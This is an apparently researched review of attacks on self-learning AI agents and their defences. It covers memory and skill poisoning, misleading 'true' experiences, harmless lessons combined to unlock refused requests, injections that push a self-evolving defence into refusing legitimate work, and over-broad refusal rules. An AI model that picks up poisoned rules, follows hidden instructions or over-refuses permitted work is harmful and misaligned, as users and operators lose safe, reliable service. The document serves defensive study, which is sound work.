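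Luo and colleagues tested two such systems, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, on search questions, office documents and spreadsheets. Half of the 40 logs in each batch contained the trigger. The agent then completed the task and also performed the extra action in 46% of triggered tasks with SkillOpt and 51% with Trace2Skill. Writing the rule directly into a skill gave a rate of 52%, so an attacker who couldn't edit the skills did almost as well as one who could. With SkillOpt, five poisoned logs out of 40 were enough to reach 39%, and five rounds of clean updates did not remove the rule.

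With GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose to about 70% on both systems. The measure counts only tasks that the agent also got right, and GPT-5.5 got more tasks right, so the rise does not show that stronger models learn hostile rules more easily. Switching to models trained as safeguards lowered the success rate from 54% to 43% for a smaller model but raised it from 48% to 52% for a larger one.

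The extra action in these tests was a harmless marker, such as copying a code into a cell. Luo and colleagues point out that a real attacker might change the payment account on an invoice, but an evolver might be more likely to reject such a rule. Harmful lessons often fail. In a preliminary study for *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) made 36 attempts at two other attacks on skill learning. The learning systems rejected 24 attempts, kept part of the behaviour in 9 and learned all of it in 3.

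### True experiences, false rules

Attackers can get around such rejections by supplying experiences that are accurate but misleading. Wang and colleagues call their version Obsessive Experience Poisoning (OEP). The attacker looks for unusual cases where a method works even though it would be wrong or wasteful elsewhere, then describes them in conversation with the agent, adding a story about the disaster that follows if the agent does anything else. In one example, an agent books a flight without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the traveller. In another, a blizzard traps a skier on the way to a cabin. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before any travel booking, and later does so for an indoor business meeting.

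The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access, but the rule can reach other users only if the agent shares its lessons between users. After ten such conversations, the GPT-4o agent misapplied the attacker's rule in 59% of maths problems, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tasks that required tools. The attack on tool tasks is an availability attack. It raised the average number of steps per task from 1.2 to 2.9, which costs the operator money, and reduced accuracy from 98% to 87%.

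The attack depends mainly on the disaster stories. When the researchers gave the agent the same cases and solutions without the stories, the attack's success rate on maths problems was 15% instead of 59%. The attack was also weak when the agent drew its rules from a batch of mostly ordinary cases, and strongest when every case in the batch came from the attacker. Few busy services would learn from such a batch, unless they sorted cases by topic and the attacker's topic was rare.

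The paper's medical examples also look less innocuous than its description of the method suggests. Each contains an answer that the attacker's text then calls a fatal error. A reviewer might well notice a series of conversations about fatal errors, even if every fact in them was correct.

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks a habit that is useful in some situations and finds real, successful episodes in which it helped. Suppose an agent has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Checking only whether they contain the same words gives the right answer for "Ann paid Bob yesterday" and "Yesterday Ann paid Bob", but the wrong answer for "Ann paid Bob" and "Bob paid Ann". A collection of episodes like the first pair supports the habit without showing when it fails.

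In a note attached to each episode, the attacker also credits the habit with the success, and chooses episodes from several categories so that the habit looks generally useful. The program that extracts skills then keeps the habit and drops the conditions that made it safe. The agent completed the task correctly in every episode, so checking the outcomes finds nothing wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested two skill-learning systems on three benchmarks: drawing inferences from sentences, recognising paraphrases and writing data-analysis code. In each test, they supplied 15 episodes and measured the share of previously correct answers that the habit made wrong. This ranged from 18% for AutoSkill, which retrieved skills only when they seemed relevant, to 96% for Trace2Skill, which loaded the skill for every task. Both extremes came from the paraphrase benchmark.

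Even a small test on ordinary sentence pairs would reveal the skill behind the 96% result, because accuracy fell from 79% to 4% on a question with two possible answers, far worse than guessing. A more careful attacker would choose a habit that fails only in rare situations, but these experiments did not test such a habit.

The attack also depends heavily on the notes. Selected successes without notes did no harm on the inference task with AutoSkill, where accuracy was 96%, compared with 94% for an unattacked agent. An employee or a data supplier might be able to choose and annotate the episodes a system learns from, but an ordinary customer could not.

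The same experiments cast doubt on how widely OEP works. When Zhang and colleagues adapted it to their two systems, it succeeded in 0% to 21% of cases. This suggests that the attack depends on how an agent forms its rules, but it does not refute Wang and colleagues' figures, because Zhang and colleagues changed the tasks, the model and the learning software.

### Harmless lessons that add up

In all these attacks, the agent ends up with at least one bad rule, but several good rules can also be dangerous together. Suppose the rental company's agent has learned three rules from helping guests. If a guest's card has expired, it may send a refund to a new card. If a guest has lost access to an email account, it may accept a new address from anyone who knows the booking number. In an emergency, it may skip the usual waiting period. Someone who finds a booking confirmation in a bin could use all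 three rules to steal a guest's refund.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, trained a language model to create such combinations in order to make an agent carry out a request that it would normally refuse. The attacking model is a dynamic attacker: it submits a harmless task, reads the lesson the agent stores, and chooses the next task based on what is still missing. Once the lessons cover everything the attack requires, the model starts a new session and rewords the forbidden request to match them.

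The researchers attacked agents built on GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two learning systems, including ReasoningBank. They used 500 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. The attack succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the best rival method, which disguises the request in a single message.

Much of this success comes from the stored lessons. For the Llama agents on the smaller benchmark, the full attack worked in 87% to 91% of attempts, compared with 26% to 31% for the reworded request alone. No single lesson was responsible. The success rate also stayed low when most of the attacker's lessons were deleted, and it rose steeply as the set neared completion.

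The attacker needs to read the lessons that their own tasks produce, which many products would not show them. The same person plants the lessons and sends the final request, so the experiments show how someone can get forbidden help from an agent, not how they can harm its other users. Because the final request is still harmful, a separate check on the agent's answer might catch the attack. Yan and colleagues' main experiments include neither such a check nor a defence that examines the memory as a whole.

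### Drift without an attacker

Agents can also learn unsafe habits from ordinary tasks, without any attacker involved. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution and reports it even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security flaws when they created and later reused their own tools.

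At the rental company, guests who get an immediate refund might give high ratings, and an agent that learns from its successes might conclude that it should refund guests before checking their claims. As with GPT-4o's flattery, this could happen without any dishonest users, so an operator who discovers such a rule cannot assume that someone planted it.

### What a check on single items misses

An obvious defence is to have another program inspect each message or memory before the agent learns from it. Wang and colleagues tested two versions against several attacks on maths problems. A filter looked for openly malicious messages, and an auditor, which was a language model, checked both messages and memories for harmful content, factual mistakes and faulty logic. The table gives each attack's success rate.

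| Attack | No defence | Filter | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 98% | 3% | 4% |
| MINJA | 69% | 65% | 15% |
| AgentPoison | 46% | 49% | 6% |
| OEP | 59% | 59% | 40% |

The auditor stopped most of the attacks that depend on false or malicious records, and it reduced OEP's success by about a third. But OEP remained by far the most successful of the four attacks, because most of its cases contain little that an auditor would object to.

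Dash and colleagues found a similar pattern with four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained visible signs such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past successes or procedures. Its overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62% after it was adapted to memory poisoning.

More training of the same kind is unlikely to close this gap, because the harm often comes from how a lesson is applied or combined with others, not from the lesson itself. Checking the roads before a winter booking in the mountains is good advice, but it becomes a bad rule when the agent forgets that it applies only to winter and mountains. The three refund rules are harmless until one person uses them together. A useful check therefore has to cover where a proposed lesson applies and what it would allow in combination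 with the lessons already in memory.

Wang and colleagues tested two defences that address the first of these questions. Having the agent search for a wider range of cases before adopting a rule reduced OEP's success on maths problems from 59% to 37%, and having several independent agents debate the proposed rule reduced it to 29%. Both defences did better than the auditor and also helped on medical questions and tool use. But they examine one proposed rule at a time, so a panel that debated the three refund rules separately could reasonably approve them all.

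## When a defence learns from real attacks

The agents in those experiments were given lessons about how to do their work. Other systems learn about security in a similar way. When an attack gets through, software retrains a filter or writes a new rule to block similar attacks. This comes close to the antifragile ideal, because each attack should make the system harder to attack. However, an attacker can also choose an attack because of the rule it will produce.

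### Retraining a filter from one example

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken even strong defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers aim to repair a filter after seeing a few attacks, rather than look for one that nobody could beat, and measured how well such repairs worked.

The researchers took six jailbreaking strategies, such as writing a harmful request in a cipher, and picked one successful example of each. A language model then wrote variations that used the same trick to ask for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers trained the filter on these variations together with ordinary requests. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by more than 15 for new attacks that used modified ones, such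 as Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher. Without the variations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with them.

All five methods in the study made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for the retrained filter, whose threshold the team had set to keep refusals at their old level. But the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which its compilers had screened for inappropriate content. Few of these requests are likely to have resembled attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how often the system would refuse harmless requests that do.

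Peng and colleagues expected rapid repair to help only if developers notice new attacks quickly and no single failure does great harm. They also warned that attackers who knew how the repair system worked might design attacks to exploit it.

### From an attack to a rule

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SED, which protects an agent by adding written rules to the agent's instructions, without retraining anything. Before each task, SED searches its library for the rules most similar to the request. It adds up to three of them to the instructions, along with any broader rules that cover them.

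Afterwards a judging model reads the whole transcript and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the judge describes the harm and how it happened, and another model turns this record into up to three rules. Otherwise SED stores nothing. Each rule states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond. For example, one rule in the published library covers users who ask the agent to play a character without restrictions.

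Finally, an organising model compares each new rule with existing ones that have similar names. It can merge two rules, place a general rule above a narrower one, or group several under a new, broader rule. The general rules are meant to catch variants that none of the specific rules cover.

Le and colleagues tested SED on an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, SED cut the attacker's success rate from 49% to 0.42%, while the best rival defence cut it to 3.7%. The agent completed 88% of its tasks under attack, up from 44%, and performed as well as before when it wasn't attacked. SED also did well against attack programs that refine their prompts in response to the agent's answers. One of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 18% of the time against SED, compared with 98% against the unprotected agent and nearly 98% against Llama Guard 3, a fixed filter.

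Much of this protection came from generalising from earlier attacks. When SED only showed the agent records of those attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42% of the time. Turning the records into rules reduced this to 28%, and organising the rules reduced it to 18%.

The researchers also tested a copy that stopped learning, a comparison missing from Cursor's and Lyft's results. Over a long series of attacks on a different agent, 23.4% succeeded with no defence, 13.4% with a library frozen after the first 100 test cases, and 9.4% with a library that kept growing. Continued learning helped, but the frozen library provided most of the benefit.

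SED's rules also blocked some legitimate work. SED wrote 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks for agents. When the researchers gave these rules to an agent doing only harmless tasks, its refusals rose from 0% to 5.1% and its average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When SED kept learning during those tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of the tasks had a legitimate goal but involved a suspicious-looking step, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked these as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

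### Storing the harmless case too

SED keeps no record of legitimate work that resembles an attack. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with a separate guard, also called Membrane, that checks each request before the agent sees it. Each entry in its memory gives the conditions for blocking a kind of attack and for allowing a similar but harmless request. For example, one entry blocks requests that use fiction or research as a pretext for asking about weapons, but allows a request to brainstorm safety measures. When a request arrives, Membrane retrieves similar entries, a model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide whether to allow the request.

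The harmless halves of the paired conditions greatly reduced refusals of harmless tasks. Without the pairs, Membrane refused 20.5% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks instead of 6.3%, though it also let through fewer attacks, 19.4% instead of 25.9%. In the main comparison, the complete system refused between 7% and 14% of harmless tasks, depending on the type of attack it was set up to stop, while every rival refused more than a quarter. This lower refusal rate came with weaker protection against some attacks. Membrane let through 53% of those that used persuasion, but the rivals that did better on these attacks refused more than half of all harmless tasks.

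Choi and colleagues also tested learning from live traffic, the situation Peng and colleagues had in mind. They left one type of attack out of the initial memory, then sent it to the guard in a stream mixed with harmless requests. The guard had to decide on each request before it could learn from it. A score that combines missed attacks and false refusals improved in 11 of 12 such tests, but false refusals alone rose in 11 of the 12. In the persuasion test on agents, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 35%, while false refusals rose from 5% to 17%.

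Choi and colleagues point out that the guard started with few examples, which made it too permissive, and that it ended up near its usual rate of false refusals. This fairly defends the overall result, but those tests were also unusually favourable to Membrane, because each attack came with a harmless counterpart that the benchmark's makers or the researchers had written beforehand. A real attacker supplies no such counterpart, and the researchers leave writing one during live use to future work.

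### An attack chosen for its rule

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, used SED's learning to make an agent refuse legitimate work. Their agent, built on a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, read messages, invited people to channels and did other tasks in AgentDojo's simulation of the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful.

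SED could write a rule that treated membership changes as suspicious regardless of their source, when the agent should have learned to ignore only those that came from outside content. The agent then refused when an authorised user asked it to add a colleague.

To isolate the effect of this episode, Noor and Jiang compared the poisoned system with a copy of SED that had learned only from an ordinary prompt injection. They froze both memories and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks in each of ten runs. The agent completed all 50 tasks with the ordinary memory and 18 with the poisoned one. With the poisoned memory, it refused at least one legitimate request in every run but still completed every unrelated task. The original injection, which had worked in all six attempts without SED, failed in all 60 attempts with it.

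This is an availability attack that security tests would miss, because a company that counted only successful injections would conclude that SED was working perfectly. A better judge would not help either, because the judge was right. OEP and SkillPoison mislead an agent with successful episodes, but here the evidence is a real attack that the defence correctly identified.

One poisoned episode was enough to broaden the rule, and adding more did not broaden it further. SED's habit of discarding harmless episodes helps explain why, since even many ordinary invitations would leave no record to weigh against the attack. In the landslide example, the attacker had to manufacture 300 cases to outnumber 200 honest ones, whereas a single poisoned episode could be all the evidence SED had about membership changes.

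SED also never deleted the rule during later harmless use. Success on the legitimate tasks recovered to between 60% and 65%, but requests to add several people at once remained affected. The effect was smaller in a second set of ten runs, with a success rate of 52% instead of 36%, though the poison again affected all ten.

### What limited the attack

The attack can start only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, because otherwise the agent does nothing harmful and SED has nothing to learn from. The Nemotron agent followed it in 15 of 16 trials across the Slack setting and a banking one, and an agent built on gpt-oss-120b did so in 13 of 16. Agents built on two newer models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, never followed it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted all 16 attempts in a separate banking test, but the paper gives no Slack figure for it.

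Better models therefore offer real protection, but there were too few trials to show that these models rule the attack out. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. An attacker needs only one success and can keep trying, because SED stores nothing from failed attempts.

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED in five more direct ways, all of which failed:

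- They tried to get the text of an injection copied into a rule, but SED wrote a defensive rule instead.
- They flooded the memory to push out a useful rule, but SED retrieves rules by relevance, so the rule stayed near the top.
- They added related rules in the hope that the organising model would combine them into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened the protection.
- They planted false reports of harm, such as fake audit logs, but the judge looked at what the agent had done and was not fooled in any of ten cases.
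- They split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps, but the judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

These tests were small, and all used one model for SED's judging and rule-writing. They suggest that an outsider can more easily make SED too strict than make it permissive.

SED's best result, 0.42%, may be partly due to unusually reliable judgements. Le and colleagues describe a judge that never sees a benchmark's answers, but according to Noor and Jiang, the code released for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's own security checker to decide which episodes to store. No real company would have such a checker. In their study, Noor and Jiang used SED's judging model instead.

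### Two ways to narrow a rule

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies. The first uses Membrane's idea: when SED writes a rule, it is also given a harmless example that resembles the attack, such as an authorised user adding someone to a channel. A person has to supply this example.

The second is an automatic test of whether the rule is too broad, run before SED stores the rule. A language model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action, and another model checks whether the rule would block any of them. A simple program also checks whether the rule forbids an action, such as adding or inviting people, regardless of who asked for it. If either check finds a problem, SED rewrites the rule, at most twice, and the new version must still detect the original attack. If no version passes, SED keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack.

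The table shows the share of legitimate membership and invitation tasks that each agent completed. The figures for gpt-oss-120b cover only tasks it could reliably complete before the poisoning.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Breadth test | 88% | 60% |

The original injection still failed every time under both remedies. Neither remedy is clearly better, since their ranking differs between models and the gap on Nemotron could be due to chance. The breadth test did help more with requests to add several people at once, which the Nemotron agent completed in 8 of 10 runs with the test and 3 of 10 with the matched example. This is presumably because one example cannot represent every kind of legitimate request.

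In the ten Nemotron runs with the breadth test, SED proposed 25 rules. Fifteen were already narrow enough, the test led SED to narrow nine more, and one stayed too broad. The agent still refused at least one legitimate request in five of the runs. In some cases it refused requests from authorised users even though the rule correctly exempted them. An agent can apply a good rule too cautiously, so checking the rule's wording is not enough.

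The breadth test may also work less well against other attacks. Its simple check looks for rules about adding people and granting access, which is the kind of rule this attack produces. If an attack led to an over-broad rule about payments or file deletion, the test would have to use a different check or rely entirely on the model's eight requests.

### False alarms without an attacker

SED can also learn an over-broad rule when nobody has attacked it. In tests with harmless but sensitive tasks, Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes marked legitimate work as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it. They did not measure how often this happens. Le and colleagues had seen the same problem in a different setting, with the payment to an investigator.

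An attacker might be able to cause such false alarms on purpose. At the rental company, a guest could make unusual but legitimate requests until the judge marked one as harmful. This attack would work even if the agent resisted every injection. Neither team tested the attack, and the judge's success against fake audit logs shows that not every trick will work.

### Poisoning Membrane

Choi and colleagues used HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to test whether an attacker could poison Membrane's memory. They first considered an attacker who controls the feedback but cannot see or edit the memory. The attacker tried to make the guard refuse harmless requests in some attacks and accept harmful ones in others.

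At a poisoning rate of 20%, the first kind raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. The second kind raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 2.1% to 2.5%. It also raised false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%, although the attacker wanted the guard to be more permissive. At a poisoning rate of 10%, neither kind had its intended effect. Membrane retrieved the poisoned entries for only a few per cent of requests, and then discarded more than a third of the entries it retrieved.

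An attacker who could write entries directly into the memory did more damage, raising false refusals to 32.1%, but the success rate of harmful requests still never exceeded 2.5%. Like SED, Membrane was easier to make too strict than too permissive.

Choi and colleagues countered the stronger attacker by weighting entries according to their provenance. Membrane ranks entries by their similarity to the request, multiplied by this weight. When the researchers lowered the weight of unvetted entries from 1 to 0.1, the poisoned entries never reached the guard, and false refusals returned to 10.8%. The researchers tested this only against poison that bypassed the normal learning process. The attack on SED went through the normal process, where poisonous and useful lessons look alike. If Membrane gave every new lesson a weight of 0.1, it might never use the good ones either.

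### Worms that trained their own filters

Security researchers faced this problem two decades ago with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Several teams had built systems that captured samples of a worm and automatically worked out a signature, a pattern that a filter could use to recognise and block it. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed how a worm's author could mislead such a system even if it labelled every sample correctly. They simulated and implemented their attacks against one such system, Polygraph.

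One version of Polygraph builds its signature from all the features that the captured samples share. An attacker can give every copy of the worm 400 meaningless extra features, so that the signature requires all 400. The worm then drops one and gets past the filter. When Polygraph uses samples of the new version to correct the signature, the worm drops another. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, a correct signature would have stopped the worm after it had infected 0.5% of them. With this trick, the worm infected 33%, even though every update to the signature reached all computers instantly.

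A second attack made another version of Polygraph block legitimate traffic. This version scored each feature by dividing its frequency in worm samples by its frequency in normal traffic, then multiplied the scores of all the features in a message. The attacker picked a set of features that usually appear together in one kind of legitimate request and put a few of them in each copy of the worm.

Suppose there are ten such features, each copy of the worm contains three of them at random, and each feature appears in 5% of legitimate requests. Each feature is six times as common in copies of the worm (30%) as in legitimate requests (5%). The worm also has one feature it needs to work, which appears in every copy but in only one legitimate request in 10,000. A copy of the worm scores 6³ × 10,000, or about 2 million. A legitimate request with all ten random features scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.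 Any threshold low enough to catch the worm will also block that request.

The defender must either let the worm through or block a kind of traffic the attacker has chosen. Newsome and colleagues suggested that spammers could force the same choice on a mail filter by putting words from job offers in their spam. Later work confirmed that the problem was not limited to Polygraph. The presentation *Limits of Learning-based Signature* gives lower bounds on how quickly any system of this type can find the right signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

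Unlike SED, Polygraph learned from normal traffic, but the attack still succeeded. Harmless examples helped Membrane and SED, but they don't guarantee protection against poisoning. Newsome and colleagues recommended identifying the features of a worm that cause the damage and ignoring the rest. In the Slack attack, that feature was the source of the instruction. The change of membership was harmful only because nobody with authority had asked for it.

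### The antivirus dispute

Newsome and colleagues' attacks had no real victims, because no system like Polygraph was yet in wide use. Antivirus companies later faced a similar attack on products that millions of people used. These companies share suspicious files through services such as VirusTotal, and some relied heavily on their rivals' verdicts.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company, of exploiting this trust (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They said its engineers had added malicious code to common, legitimate files and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival programs would mark the altered file as dangerous, and would also mark the original if the two were similar enough. The former employees said the campaign lasted more than ten years and that its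 targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that it had itself been a victim of such an attack in 2012.

There is good evidence that someone carried out attacks of this kind, though nobody has publicly established who. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began to quarantine harmless printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's malware research, told Reuters that someone had inserted bad code into a copy of the legitimate file. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files altered in the same way. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident.

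Kaspersky Lab openly ran an experiment to show how easily false alarms spread. It labelled harmless files as malicious and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Reuters reports that there were ten files and that as many as 14 other companies declared them dangerous within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab's own statement mentions 20 files. Kalkuhl (2010), one of its analysts, described a clean file that more than 20 scanners flagged as malicious some months after a deliberate false alarm.

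A Russian competitor, Dr.Web, tried something similar without labelling anything as malicious. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and told it they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half of all products did. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked its rivals.

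The false alarms became less common once companies stopped accepting each other's verdicts without checking them. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that waves of doctored files had arrived about four times a year for four years, and that they stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection. Sharov said that a good antivirus company also keeps a large collection of clean files and uses it to catch false alarms before releasing an update, a safeguard that resembles Noor and Jiang's breadth test. He admitted that no collection can be complete, so it may lack a harmless program that few people use.

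## Deciding which events may teach the system

An admission test is a check that an event or a proposed lesson must pass before a system may learn from it. An antivirus company uses one when it tries each update on a collection of clean files. The test can be based on where the material came from, how many people supplied it, what it contains, or how the system behaves after learning from it. Most admission tests reject some honest evidence along with the poisoned material.

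### Where the material came from

Provenance labels let software treat a user's typed request differently from a sentence in an email the agent read. They are mainly useful against prompt injections that end up in memory.

An agent can easily lose the label when it condenses its notes. Suppose a web page tells agents to resume a certain workflow whenever they set up a monitor. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program that writes memories can store this as the user's own habit. The note contains nothing malicious and no longer gives any reason to distrust it. When the language model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, agents later carried out the attacker's action in 93% of synthetic cases.

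Xu and colleagues' defence keeps the label in a separate field that only the platform can write. A claim based on several sources gets the authority of the least trusted one. Before the agent acts, a simple program compares this authority with the risk of the action. Reading a page requires little authority, but a payment requires a confirmation that the user gave through the interface. False text on a web page stating that the user has confirmed something doesn't change the page's authority. In tests that assumed the platform had labelled everything correctly, no unauthorised high-risk action got past this check. Every legitimate high-risk task in the tests came with a recorded confirmation, so the results don't show how often the check would interrupt ordinary work.

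*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how often planted items later cause wrong actions. Six models each worked as a simulated office assistant, paying invoices and sending reports over 60 sessions, and each faced 150 planted items. Without a defence, these items caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Showing the models the labels without enforcing them cut the rate to about 1% or less for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama.

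When the software enforced the labels by refusing to act on an untrusted memory until the user confirmed it, no planted item succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, 4.7% succeeded because the simulated user carelessly approved one bad request in ten. With a user who approved half of them, 15% succeeded.

With the defence on and no attacker present, all six models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without the defence. The figure was the same for every model because 15 of the 105 requests relied for the first time on a fact from an outside document, such as a supplier's new bank account, and each of these required the user to answer one question or confirm the fact. Afterwards the software treated the fact as if the user had stated it. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might copy the account number from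 the same fraudulent email the software had read.

Labels caused more trouble when the software merged trusted and untrusted notes. The merged note took the lower level of trust, so cautious models asked the user for details the user had already given. With labels but no enforcement, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests without asking, and 80 of its 155 exchanges with the user were about such details. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved this problem.

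Another approach uses labels only to rank memories, so that less trusted ones are less likely to reach the model. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this reduced attack success only from 63% to 52%.

These defences treat the user as trusted, which suits a personal assistant. At the rental company, the guest is the user and may also be the attacker, so labelling the guest's story only as "user" would give it too much authority. Guests should be able to make decisions about their own bookings but not set rules for everyone else, so the label would also have to record whose future tasks a lesson is allowed to affect.

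### How much one account may contribute

A company can limit how many events from one account enter the training data. This stops a lone attacker who casts 200 votes from a single account. It also reduces the influence of honest heavy users, such as a travel agent who reports the same fault for dozens of clients.

A gentler rule discounts repeated reports, for instance by giving n reports from one account a combined weight of √n. A hundred reports from one account then count as 10, but an attacker can recover the full weight of 100 by sending one report from each of 100 accounts. Any rule that discounts repeated reports from one account has this weakness, and most attackers can afford fake accounts.

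The limit works better if it applies to something that costs more to multiply, such as a paid booking. If the cheapest booking costs $100, 300 fake failures tie up $30,000. But if the poisoned agent starts refunding those bookings, the attacker gets the money back. The company could instead count only guests who have completed an earlier stay, but that would ignore every first-time guest whose road was blocked.

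Software can also treat accounts that share a payment card or device as one account, but this also groups together families and colleagues who share them. None of these limits stops an attacker who recruits real customers, or one who needs only a single event, as in the attack on SED.

### What a filter can find in the text

A content filter inspects the text of an event or memory, but subtle poison often gets through because it looks like the facts and experiences an agent is supposed to keep. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend starting with precise rules about what an agent may store.

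Three studies from 2026 tested filters and similar defences for agent memory. Gao and colleagues tested twelve defences on 1,227 poisoning cases with ten models. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including on attacks that use only true experiences. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how often four defences rejected something harmless in ordinary conversations with no attacks. The table shows some of the results.

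| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check (Gao and colleagues) | 63% | 20% | Tuned to reject about 15% of harmless memories |
| Judging model (Gao and colleagues) | 63% | 18% | Tuned to reject about 15% of harmless memories |
| Task Shield (Pan and colleagues) | 59% | 54% | Made 1.2% of correct answers wrong |
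| A-MemGuard (Pan and colleagues) | 59% | 51% | Made 2.4% of correct answers wrong |
| Search for injection phrases (Bhowmik) | Not tested | Not tested | Rejected no messages |
| Anomaly detector (Bhowmik) | Not tested | Not tested | Rejected 0.4% of messages |
| Filter on retrieved memories (Bhowmik) | Not tested | Not tested | Rejected 2.2% of memories |

Bhowmik's fourth defence, a provenance check, also rejected nothing, but only because the data treated every message as the user's own.

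The consistency check rejects new memories that seem to overwrite trusted ones, such as a changed web address. With this check, only 5% of attacks succeeded when the poison was a single false record, but 23% succeeded when the attacker split it into several plausible statements, and 28% when it was an instruction that mattered only in a later situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end financial report. Combining this check with the source ranking and a filter for unusual content reduced overall attack success to 11%.

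Agents with the consistency check still got about 94% of clean tasks right, but this figure does not measure the harm from false rejections, because the clean tasks needed only the background memories, which the check admitted automatically. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues rejected every update and then asked the agents questions that depended on a legitimate one. Attack success was only 3.7%, but the agents answered just 2.2% of those questions correctly. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter that, under its chosen settings, rejected all 23 candidate memories and left the agent's memory empty.

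Even a low rejection rate can affect many tasks. Bhowmik's filter on retrieved memories judged ten memories for each question, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A review of 50 rejections found only two justified. Of the other 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases. None of the four defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though a loss of a few percentage points could have gone undetected. The filter received each memory as a short note, without the question or the source conversation, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both.

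Pan and colleagues' results show a more basic limit: a filter that checks one memory at a time cannot detect that others are missing. In some of their attacks, every experience is authentic and successful, and the attacker affects only which ones the agent keeps or the order in which it learns from them. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 29% of test questions correctly after learning from a selection made to mislead it, and 96% after learning from the whole pool, though the whole pool also gave it more evidence. A-MemGuard cut the success rate of attacks on the order from 57% to 21%, but made no real difference against attacks on the selection.

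A model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession. Researchers call this subliminal learning and have found it in GPT-4o and smaller open models.

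The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less computation because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. If that is right, companies could reduce the risk by training differently, but a filter applied to the numbers would still find nothing to remove. The experiment used text written by a model, so it matters most to companies that train on AI output. Recording which model wrote the text, and under what instructions, may protect them better than any inspection of its content.

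### Testing what a lesson does

Developers can also measure how a candidate training example affects the system. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method of this kind, called "reject on negative impact", to counter attackers who send spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. When such messages made up 1% of the training mail, the spam filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

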